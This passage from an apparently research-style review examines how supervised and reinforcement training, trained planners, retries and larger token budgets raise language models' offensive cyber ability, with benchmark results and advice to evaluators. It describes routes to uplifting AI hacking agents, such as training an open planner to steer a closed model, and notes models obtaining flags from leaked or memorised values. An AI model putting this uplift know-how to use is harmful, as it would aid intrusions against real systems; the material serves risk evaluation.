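The full training raised the score from 3.0% to 24.2% on AutoPenBench and from 7.5% to 15.0% on Cybench. By the test applied to gpt-oss above, the seven new solutions on AutoPenBench are a statistically significant gain if the model still solves every task it solved before, but the three on Cybench are not. Kong and colleagues also conclude that the two stages reinforce each other. This would be important, but their evidence is that the full training solved five more AutoPenBench tasks than either stage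 alone, which is just short of significant.

SFT's failure is surprising, since it contributed most of the gain in the Linux study. The difference may come from the recordings. Normann and colleagues used recordings of a model working in the same harness as the model being trained, whereas Kong and colleagues used commands that people had typed and asked another model to invent the reasoning behind each one.

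These results are evidence of transfer, because the trial-and-error stage used one benchmark and the tests used two others. But the trained model's apparent tie with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench is largely due to the test conditions. Kong and colleagues allowed 15 turns per attempt, and Claude solved 15% of the tasks in three attempts. Zhuo and colleagues allowed 40 turns in a different harness, and Claude solved 30% in one attempt.

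### Training a planner around a closed model

The studies so far trained the model that does the hacking, which requires access to its weights. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a planner, a separate model that writes a short strategy for another model, the executor, to carry out. The strategy covers where in a program to look, what kind of input to build and how to check the result. The executor stays unchanged.

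The tasks came from CyberGym, where an agent's input counts only if it crashes the flawed version of the program in the right way and leaves the repaired version running. Du and colleagues trained the planner, an open-weight Qwen model, on 260 tasks and tested it on 200 others. They combined SFT with GRPO and gave partial credit by grading attempts on eight levels of progress, from doing nothing useful to fully reproducing the flaw, so the planner could learn from groups of attempts that all failed as long as some got further than others.

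The table gives the share of test tasks solved in up to eight attempts. "Independent attempts" start afresh each time. The three other methods pass on notes about earlier failures.

| Executor | Independent attempts | Notes, no planner | Notes and untrained planner | Notes and trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |
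| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |

Du and colleagues emphasise the 12 to 15 point gain over the untrained planner. But every executor did better with notes alone than with the untrained planner, so part of that gain only made up for the harm done by the untrained planner's poor advice. Compared with the best method without training, the trained planner gained 7 points with GPT-5.4 mini, 4 with GLM 5.1 and 7.5 with GPT-5.5. None of these differences is clearly significant by itself if the two sets of results are treated as independent, but all three favour the trained planner, and a task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive.

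The gain is larger when the attacker has only one attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 23.5% of the tasks on its first independent attempt and 47.0% with the trained planner. With notes but no planner, it needed two attempts to reach 50%.

Even a modest gain matters here because GPT-5.5 is a closed model, and an attacker who can't obtain its weights can still train an open model to direct it. The planner learned only from GPT-5.4 mini's attempts, yet it also improved the results of the two other executors without further training. An attacker or an evaluator could therefore train the planner with a cheap executor and then use it with an expensive one. This weakens the argument that training is irrelevant to models that attackers can only prompt. The developer keeps some control, since it can block users or have the model refuse. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, refused a task in one trial before doing any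 useful work.

Du and colleagues don't report results for a planner trained only with SFT, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from RL. They also split CyberGym by task rather than by software project, so the planner may have practised on other flaws in the programs it was tested on. They describe transfer to other benchmarks as an open question.

### Attacking a network that fights back

None of these tests includes a defender who responds to the attack. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) uses two simulated networks in which an automated defender, itself trained with RL, detects intrusions and restores machines. The attacker also has a trainable planner, based on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. A frozen model turns the planner's strategy into a program, which the simulator runs against the defender.

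This design lets the researchers compare prompting and RL directly with the same planner. In the first simulator, CAGE 4, they measured how far four defenders' scores fell below their scores against the simulator's standard attacker.

| Attacker | Average worsening of the four defenders' scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as planner, prompted | 49% |
| 7B planner, prompted to reason step by step | 52% |
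| 7B planner, prompted normally | 183% |
| 7B planner after RL | 628% |

The advantage of RL is large, but the percentages exaggerate it because some defenders lost few points to the standard attacker, so even a small additional loss becomes a large percentage increase. The trained planner made the defenders lose between 1.3 and 4.2 times as many points as the normally prompted one. Asking the planner to reason step by step cut its effect by more than two-thirds. Masukawa and colleagues developed their prompts around the 7B model, which probably explains why it did better than GPT-4o.

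In the other simulator, CyberWheel, the language model reduced the defender's score by 54% with normal prompting and by 99% after training. A conventional RL attacker that used no language model did slightly better, at 101%. Its success suggests that any attacker that could practise against this defender could beat it easily.

The researchers trained a separate planner for each defender and tested it against the same defender, with new random starting conditions. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can practise against an exact copy of the target's defences, and don't show that the skill carries over to other defenders. The simulators also replace the technical work with abstract actions such as "exploit this host", so RL improved the choice of targets and timing but not the ability to write an exploit.

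### Why weak models gain most

Only the Linux study isolates what RL adds after a successful SFT stage. RL mainly made the model more reliable. Of the 17 extra successes, 15 came from exercises that the model could already solve some of the time, and the largest improvements came where it had succeeded in about half its runs. This fits how GRPO works, since a group of attempts gives the strongest training signal when half of them succeed. RL barely helped on the one exercise that the model never solved after SFT.

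Reliability matters most in attacks with many steps, but most of the improvement in reliability would not show up in a score such as the pass@12 that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss, which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

Weak models gain the most because many of their failures are easy to correct with practice. Llama-3.1-8B answered before its code had run, and Qwen3 4B ran out of rounds because it tried too few passwords. A model already trained extensively as an agent makes fewer mistakes of this kind, which is probably partly why gpt-oss gained so little. Weak models also have more room to improve. Claude Opus 4.7 already had the maximum score on the twelve Linux exercises, so more training couldn't have raised it.

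But a model can also be too weak for RL, as happened on the harder cryptography puzzles. The largest gains should therefore come from models that succeed occasionally and fail for ordinary reasons, or from models that SFT has brought to that point. The planner experiment is a partial exception to the pattern, because GPT-5.5 was the strongest executor and gained at least as much over notes alone as the others did. However, the training improved a weaker model's advice, so the result is only weak evidence of how much GPT-5.5 would gain from RL on its own attempts.

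The gains also tend to stay close to the practice tasks. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) review 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and similarly conclude that the gains of systems specialised for one kind of attack stay largely within narrow classes of task. They are more optimistic about RLVR, which they say enables agents to discover undocumented attack strategies. The experiments here give little support to that claim. The Linux exercises use documented mistakes, and CyberGym uses known flaws. The planner in *TRIDENT* learned to abandon suspicious decoy machines, a tactic that was new to the simulator's standard attacker but is familiar to human intruders.

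An evaluator therefore can't add the 52 points that Qwen3 4B gained to a frontier model's score, or assume that training a model on one family of weakness shows the most it could do on another. To estimate what an attacker could get from a particular model, the evaluator has to train that model, or at least a planner for it, on the kinds of attack that matter, and report results for familiar and unfamiliar families separately.

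## Training against prompting and repeated attempts at equal cost

Most of these experiments compare a trained model with the same model before training. But an attacker who skips the training could spend the money on more attempts, longer attempts or a better harness. In May 2025, Wei and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, compared these options on a single budget of eight hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36.

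### Five ways to spend eight hours

The attacker in this study gets no outside help, such as a stronger model to imitate or write-ups by human experts. It can use compute before the attack in two ways. In self-training, the model attempts practice tasks and is then trained on its own successes through SFT. In workflow refinement, the model rewrites part of the harness, tests the new version on the practice tasks and tries to improve on it.

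The other three methods use compute during the attack. The attacker can make more attempts, allow more rounds in each attempt, or refine the prompt. In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its last failed attempt and writes advice on what to stop doing and what to try instead in the next one.

The methods an attacker can use depend on the target. Attackers can retry as often as they like on a target they can reset or copy, such as a stolen list of scrambled passwords. Wei and colleagues call such targets "non-stateful". A "stateful" target retains the effects of earlier attempts, as when a website blocks an address that has sent it a suspicious request. Retries and prompt refinement both need a fresh start, so against a stateful target the attacker can only allow more rounds or prepare in advance.

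The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on the 90 solvable tasks in InterCode CTF. The researchers split these into 54 tasks for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. With 20 rounds per attempt, the untrained model had a pass@1 of 0.58 on the test tasks.

Eight hours was enough for 33 attempts at each test task with the untrained model, 15 with prompt refinement, or about three with a self-trained model. The self-trained model got so few because collecting the recordings and fine-tuning took six of the eight hours. This comparison puts training at a disadvantage because there were only 36 targets. An attacker with ten times as many targets and ten times as many hours would still need to train only once. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, that attacker could make about 30 attempts per target with the trained model,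 nearly as many as without training.

### What the budget bought

The headline improvement, more than 40% relative to the 0.58 baseline, came from prompt refinement, not fine-tuning. The paper's abstract doesn't name the method, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for evidence in favour of training. An appendix allows a closer comparison by counting the test tasks each version of the agent failed.

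| Method | Attempts per task | Average test tasks solved, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 1 | 19.8 |
| More rounds (30 instead of 20) | 1 | 20.9 |
| Workflow refinement, two revisions | 1 | 22.8 |
| Self-training, 5 epochs | 1 | 19.2 |
| Self-training, 10 epochs | 1 | 19.4 |
| Plain retries | 10 | 29.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 29.3 |

Making ten attempts instead of one mattered far more than anything else. Plain retries beat the baseline by about 39%, and prompt refinement solved only a third of a task more than plain retries did. Refinement also costs about twice as much per attempt, so the same money buys about twice as many plain retries. Wei and colleagues conclude that refinement poses the highest risk of the five methods, but these counts support that only weakly. The count for plain retries may also be too low. If the researchers drew each set of ten attempts from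 12 recorded runs with replacement, as they did for their confidence intervals, a typical set would contain only about seven different runs.

Extra rounds helped little, and hardly at all on harder tests. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds changed the number of tasks the agent solved from 6.5 to 6.8 out of 200 on NYU CTF, and from 2.6 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench. The agent often got stuck. In one attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, it began repeating itself in the fifth round and kept doing so until the end.

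### Self-training and the loss of diversity

For self-training, the researchers ran the model once through the development tasks and trained it on the 33 successful trajectories. After five epochs, or full passes over the trajectories, its pass@k on the test tasks was higher than the untrained model's at every k plotted. After ten epochs, its pass@1 on the development tasks rose further, but its pass@k at larger k fell on both sets. Training had made its attempts more alike, so when one failed, the next was more likely to fail in the same way.

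The failure counts conflict with the result for five epochs, since they imply that the trained agent solved slightly fewer tasks than the untrained one. Two measurements of the same untrained agent also differ by about one task (19.8 and 20.9), so any benefit was probably too small to detect reliably with 36 tasks. The counts do fit the loss of diversity, since the agent got stuck repeating itself on 1.8 tasks per run after ten epochs, up from 0.9.

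This is weak evidence against training in general. Zhuo and colleagues also saw no gain when they trained a 14B model on only a hundred trajectories. A model trained to imitate its own successes has no solutions in its training data for the tasks it failed. Wei and colleagues point out that real attackers could use RL instead.

### How many attempts a training run is worth

If training raises a model's success rate on a task from p to q, the untrained model needs n independent attempts to have the same chance of success:

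n = ln(1 − q) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The table applies this to a trained model that succeeds half the time. It assumes each attempt costs $10, the average that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) for attempts of up to 50 million tokens.

| Success rate before training | Untrained attempts needed to match 50% | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | $70 |
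| 1% | 69 | $690 |
| 0.1% | 693 | $6,930 |
| 0% | No number is enough | – |

Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the true numbers are higher. But even several thousand dollars is little to pay for access to a valuable target, and the 367 attempts OpenAI estimated for gpt-oss would be affordable too. If the attacker can retry freely, many attempts can therefore replace training as long as the model sometimes succeeds. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can help when the model never succeeds.

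### The dispute over what RLVR adds

The best-known evidence that it can't is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an untrained 32B model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The untrained models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained ones solved. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly found that after RLVR, models lost the ability to solve more questions than they gained, even as their accuracy on a single attempt improved.

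One reply is that allowing many attempts overstates the untrained model's ability, because the model can reach the right answer to a mathematics question through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that RLVR then helps at every number of attempts. This reply is weak for hacking, because a model can hardly guess a random flag. It also doesn't explain the programming results of Yue and colleagues, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

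Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a stronger reply in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a family of programming puzzles with its own language, so that no model could have seen it before. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RL also failed, because there were no successful attempts to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, eventually reaching 100%.

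An evaluator who had stopped that run after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. Given the 12,800 failed attempts, the original success rate was unlikely to be above about 0.02%. It may not have been exactly zero, but it was too low for retries to be a practical substitute for training. In separate experiments, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

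Hacking may also differ from mathematics because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might extend a model's abilities further in tasks with many turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a seven-billion-parameter model that searched short collections of text. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, with 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 77 and the RL-trained model solved 81. RL gained five questions and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between RL and SFT is clearer. A model trained with SFT on the same training questions solved only 73, missing nine that the RL model solved and solving one that the RL model missed.

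Linked searches resemble an intrusion more than a mathematics test does, though finding facts in ten paragraphs is much easier than an intrusion. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that RL could produce such gains by improving steps the model can already do, until it can complete a chain of them. The same thing happened in the earlier example of the ten-step intrusion.

Both effects can occur in the same training run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model became able to solve some problems early in training that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The table gives the average over two hard tests.

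| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs therefore added almost nothing to pass@1 and took 4.6 points off pass@256. Chen and colleagues explain that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the hard tests. (Their method penalises failures directly, so eight failures still give a signal, unlike in GRPO.)

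The lost problems may be the ones that matter most for a risk assessment. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training is most likely to lose the problems that the untrained model solves only through repeated sampling. The evidence on whether longer training helps is mixed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range of problems a model can solve may narrow at first and then widen if training continues. The sudden success on the programming puzzles fits this, but Chen and colleagues saw the losses grow with more training.

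If RLVR only makes rare successes more common, an evaluator interested in resettable targets could skip it and give the untrained model many attempts. But if RLVR can add new ability, the evaluator has to train the model to see what it can do. Nobody knows in advance which is true of a particular model and task, so a careful evaluator would test both the trained and untrained models and count a task as solved if either solves it. In the experiment with linked searches, the untrained and RL-trained models together solved 82 questions, one more than the better model alone, though with twice as many attempts. Evaluators should also save versions from early in training, before the model's outputs have lost much of their variety.

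### One chance against a live target

The dispute matters much less for a target that remembers failures, because both sides agree that RLVR improves the first attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure alerts the defenders and ends the attack with probability d. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens gets in with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

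| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Untrained model (p = 10%) | Trained model (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

Training saves only time and money when failed attempts are harmless, but when half of them end the attack, the trained model is more than three times as likely to break in as the untrained one. A high pass@k for the untrained model would not show this difference.

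Training can also change how a model searches. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes models trained for security work. The untrained model repeatedly submits possible proofs of concept and uses the checker's feedback to guide its next attempts, while the trained version reaches a correct one with fewer submissions. This difference may not matter to an attacker with a private copy of the software, but on a live system each extra submission is another chance for someone to notice the attack.

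Many real attacks fall between the two kinds of target. An attacker can install the same software as the victim, try exploits on that copy until one works, and then use it once on the real system. Retries can replace training for developing the exploit, but not for handling anything specific to the victim's network, which the attacker first sees during the intrusion.

### Larger token budgets

An attacker can also let a single attempt run for longer, which doesn't require resetting the target. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

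Larger token budgets substantially improve the best models' results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates how long a security task can be, in skilled human time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to about 14. On cyber ranges, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The increase required no particular skill from the person running the model.

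A small token budget can make training look more valuable than it is. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose training raised those rates to 25% and 35%. The gain from training would be 20 points at two million tokens but only five at 50 million. Comparing the trained model at the large budget with the untrained one at the small budget would show a gain of 30 points, but an attacker could get 25 of those from the larger budget without any training.

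This pattern is likely whenever training mainly teaches a model to work faster. The small model that Normann and colleagues trained, for instance, lost nearly all its lead over DeepSeek V3.2 when the limit rose from 20 rounds to 60. Experiments with tight limits may therefore overstate how much training would help an attacker who can let the model run longer.

The models in those experiments may also be poor guides to newer ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder often wasted its extra rounds repeating itself, whereas AISI finds that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones. For a frontier model, a larger budget is therefore a stronger alternative to training than it is for a small model. Neither AISI nor Wei and colleagues tested this by training a frontier model and comparing it with the original at large budgets.

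Larger budgets would help less against a live target. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions within a single attempt, so a long attempt can contain many retries. Defenders also have more time to notice a long intrusion. AISI's ranges are easier in this respect because they lack security features found in real systems.

An evaluator should run the trained and untrained models at several budgets, including the most the assumed attacker could afford, to separate the effect of training from that of a larger budget. At $10 per attempt, a million dollars would pay for 100,000 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. A baseline of one attempt at two million tokens greatly understates what the untrained model can do for an attacker with that much money.

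## What released models show

Some developers release models that already include security training. These are closer to what an attacker would download than the models in the academic experiments, and some are much larger. But a released model usually differs from its base or its predecessor in several ways, so it is harder to tell what the security training did.

### Models tuned for penetration testing

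Several groups have tuned open-weight models for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The best evidence of the effect of tuning would be scores for the tuned model and its base, run in the same harness on tasks that require an actual attack.

Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) built xOffense by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on worked examples of penetration tests with the reasoning written out. They put the model in a harness with separate agents for exploring a target, scanning it for flaws and exploiting them. He and colleagues report that xOffense solved 24 of the 33 tasks in AutoPenBench (72.72%). VulnBot, the earlier system on which xOffense is based, solved 10 (30.3%).

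Fourteen extra tasks are too many to be luck, but VulnBot is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of tuning. It used a larger general-purpose model, and xOffense also gives its agents partial information about the target, such as the services it runs. The fair baseline is the untuned Qwen3-32B with the same agents and information.

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B has been properly compared with its base model, but only on knowledge questions. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, trained Llama 3.1 8B further on about five billion tokens of security text. Three of their four security tests are multiple-choice. The fourth, root cause mapping, requires identifying the type of weakness behind a vulnerability from its description. They also tested WhiteRabbitNeo V2, a pair of uncensored Llama 3.1 models that another group tuned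 for offensive security. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec 8B | WhiteRabbitNeo 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | WhiteRabbitNeo 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 62.3 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| CTIBench, root cause mapping | 63.0 | 72.0 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| CyberMetric | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| SecBench | 73.5 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 83.2 | 83.6 |

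Foundation-Sec gained nine points on root cause mapping and little or nothing on the two general security quizzes. A later version for dialogue also beat its base on root cause mapping, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). WhiteRabbitNeo never differs from its base by more than 0.6 points. Its tuning may still have had an effect, because a quiz doesn't measure whether a model refuses fewer requests or handles hacking tools better, which are the changes an attacker would want.

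These tests are therefore weak evidence about hacking ability in either direction. CAIBench, a large collection of security tests, supports this conclusion, as its creators found that a model's security knowledge doesn't translate into an ability to attack or defend. Other tuned models listed by He and colleagues include Cipher, a seven-billion-parameter model that learned from 300 write-ups and matched Llama 3 70B. These researchers caution that specialised systems are hard to compare because their developers use different benchmarks.

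SecGemini, a security version of Google's closed Gemini Flash model, scored about 86% on both CTIBench tests, well above every other model that Kassianik and colleagues list. The score doesn't show how much tuning helped, because their table has no score for the standard Gemini Flash and SecGemini can also look up current threat intelligence, which probably helps on questions about threats.

### Hacking practice inside a general model

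Ordinary training for general-purpose models now includes hacking. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two open-weight models, Pro and Flash, whose RL tasks covered programming, office work, design and security. Security made up 4% of the tasks. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for Pro, so if cost was proportional to the number of tasks, the security part cost about $100,000. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a budget in the millions, which would easily cover that.

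In each security task, the model receives a program's source code, a runnable copy and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Xiaomi chose this kind of task partly because there are so many examples. OSS-Fuzz, a public project that tests open-source software with unusual inputs to find crashes, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, compared with 658 challenges in CTF-Dojo.

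Xiaomi rewards a model for crashing a program only if the type of flaw and the function where the crash occurred both match the original crash report. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a model rewarded for any crash would learn to find the easiest one. The check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same crash, whereas a language model acting as judge may not.

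Xiaomi rejected CyberGym's check, which accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and fails the check. If the repaired version also contains unrelated fixes, an input that triggers a different flaw can pass.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 338 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. In 205 of those, the repaired version still contained a flaw that fitted the description. In another 110, the description and the patch referred to a different flaw from the one in the crash report. In one run they examined, GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, passed 85.3% of the tasks, but its score fell to 78.8% when they counted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw.

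Ding and Wu used a language model to reach many of these verdicts and have not validated them independently. The correction also matters less for a risk assessment than for a leaderboard, because a model that triggers a different real flaw has still found a way to crash the program.

Xiaomi's stricter rule can reject correct inputs, since one flaw can crash a program in several places. Of the 1,187 passing inputs that Ding and Wu judged to hit the right flaw, 405 did not match the original report on crash type and the first three functions involved. Xiaomi's rule uses only one function, so it would reject fewer correct inputs than this comparison would. Xiaomi also tells the model which function has to crash, which makes the task fairer but easier than working from a vague bug report.

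### Scores before and after

The table compares MiMo-V2.6's scores, in percent, with those of the previous generation. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score on the last three tests among the closed models Xiaomi lists.

| Test | What the model has to do | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, with Xiaomi's corrections | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
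| MiMo Cyber Bench | In-house security tasks | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex flaw from a bug report | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Progress through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | Build a working exploit | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Flash matches the larger Pro on CyberGym, which tests the skill both models were trained on, but scores only a third as high on ExploitGym. Training may have helped Flash catch up with Pro at triggering flaws but not at building exploits. This fits the academic experiments, in which gains from RL stayed close to the training tasks.

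Comparing the two generations can't isolate the effect of the security practice, because everything else improved too. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the score rose from 19.0% for V2.5 Pro to about 72% for V2.6 Pro. V2.6 Pro already scored 58.4% before RL, so roughly three-quarters of the gain came from earlier changes. If the security gains split the same way, RL on all subjects combined would account for only about a quarter of them.

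CyberGym may also overstate the new models' ability, since some of its tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, which also supplied the training tasks. Xiaomi's description of how it built the security tasks doesn't mention removing CyberGym's flaws from them. V2.5 Pro's score of exactly zero on the in-house test is also odd, given its 40% on CyberGym. The in-house tasks may be much harder, or the old model may have had trouble with the test setup.

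Xiaomi released a smaller model alongside these two that allows a cleaner comparison. Its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 5.7% on a reduced version of the in-house test. SFT on data generated by MiMo, about a seventh of it on security, raised this to 31.3%, and RL on about 1,000 security tasks then raised it to 47.0%. Because the RL stage covered only security, the 15.7-point gain is a reasonable estimate of what RL on security tasks added. However, the estimate applies only to closely related tasks, because Xiaomi drew the test from the same kinds of task as the training set.

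The 5.7% baseline may understate what the original model could do. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B without extra training three times on each of ten CyberGym tasks. It succeeded in 12 of the 30 runs (40%). These tasks also involve triggering known flaws, so the gap between 40% and 5.7% must come from the choice of tasks, the strictness of the check or the harness. If the harness is responsible, some of Xiaomi's gain came from learning to use it.

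García-Carrasco and colleagues tested twelve configurations of small Qwen models, each on a single graphics card, and the best configuration succeeded in 21 of 30 runs. In almost every run they examined, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly guessed what was wrong. It failed when it could not turn that guess into a working input. Xiaomi's training rewards exactly this step, which may be why a thousand tasks were enough to produce a clear gain.

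Xiaomi also measured how well gains carry over to other harnesses, although only for programming. It trained the nine-billion-parameter model with four harnesses and tested it with those and three others. On an in-house programming test, RL added an average of 7.4 points with the four training harnesses and 3.9 with the other three. If the same pattern holds for hacking, an evaluator who uses a different harness from the developer's might see only about half of the gain.

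### What is left for an evaluator to add

If a developer has already trained a model on hacking, further training by an evaluator will probably add less. Similarly, malicious fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively on agent skills with RL.

GRPO makes this worse on tasks that a model has nearly mastered. Xiaomi had the model attempt each task 16 times. If V2.6 Pro had a 94% chance of success on each attempt at such tasks, about 37% of the groups of 16 attempts would contain no failures, so the model would learn nothing from them. The real share is probably higher, because a model's failures tend to cluster on a few hard tasks.

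A model has more room to improve at skills its developer didn't target. Xiaomi describes triggering known flaws as a foundation for exploit development, but V2.6 Pro still fails most of ExploitGym. An evaluator with a limited budget would probably learn more by training V2.6 Pro to build exploits than by training it to reproduce more crashes. The evaluator therefore needs to know which skills the developer has already covered.

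Prior training also makes the elicitation gain a misleading measure of how dangerous a model is. Suppose one model's score rises from 20% to 50% under an evaluator's training, while another's, whose developer had already trained it on similar tasks, rises from 70% to 73%. The first model's gain is ten times larger, but an attacker would prefer the second model. Evaluators should therefore compare final scores and treat the gain mainly as a measure of what ordinary prompting would have missed.

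An evaluator may also have to assume a better-equipped attacker than before. Xiaomi published the nine-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 security tasks with automatic checks, and the RL software. An attacker who starts from this release has far less to build than Normann and colleagues, who wrote their own task generators. Applying it to a much larger model would still take expertise and computing power, but the shortage of training data is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025.

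### How far open models trail closed ones

If further training adds little to the best open-weight models, the risk from them depends mostly on how good they are at hacking when released. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates.

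| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on 70 short tasks | Result on The Last Ones, a 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few ranges. The models had five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That token limit doesn't seem to explain the result, since the matches stayed the same when AISI allowed 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks.

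AISI did no elicitation specific to these models and says its setup probably underestimates their abilities slightly. A slight underestimate is plausible for models that have already had a lot of agent training, but AISI would have to train them further to confirm it.

Runs with equal token budgets can also differ greatly in price. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. The extra runs wouldn't help if DeepSeek always got stuck at the same step, but a comparison at equal cost might show a shorter lag on targets that allow retries.

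A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability at any moment. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched closed models from February. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 was therefore well behind the best closed models available that June, even though its lag was only four months. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

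### How models get the flag

When people compare released models, they assume that a solved task demonstrates the skill it is meant to test. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, checked this in the records of 1,435 CTF attempts by six leading models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including InterCode CTF and Cybench. Depending on the benchmark, the records showed an actual exploit for only 62% to 87% of the flags recovered. In other cases the model read a flag that was already exposed, remembered it or worked it out in its reasoning.

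Counting only flags with a recorded exploit lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall and close to zero on challenges from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. A small lead on a capture-the-flag leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that one model is better at hacking than another.

However, this stricter count probably excludes too much. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had derived the flag in 115 of these cases and recalled it from training in only nine. A model that deciphers a message without running a program has still solved the puzzle, even though there is no exploit to record.

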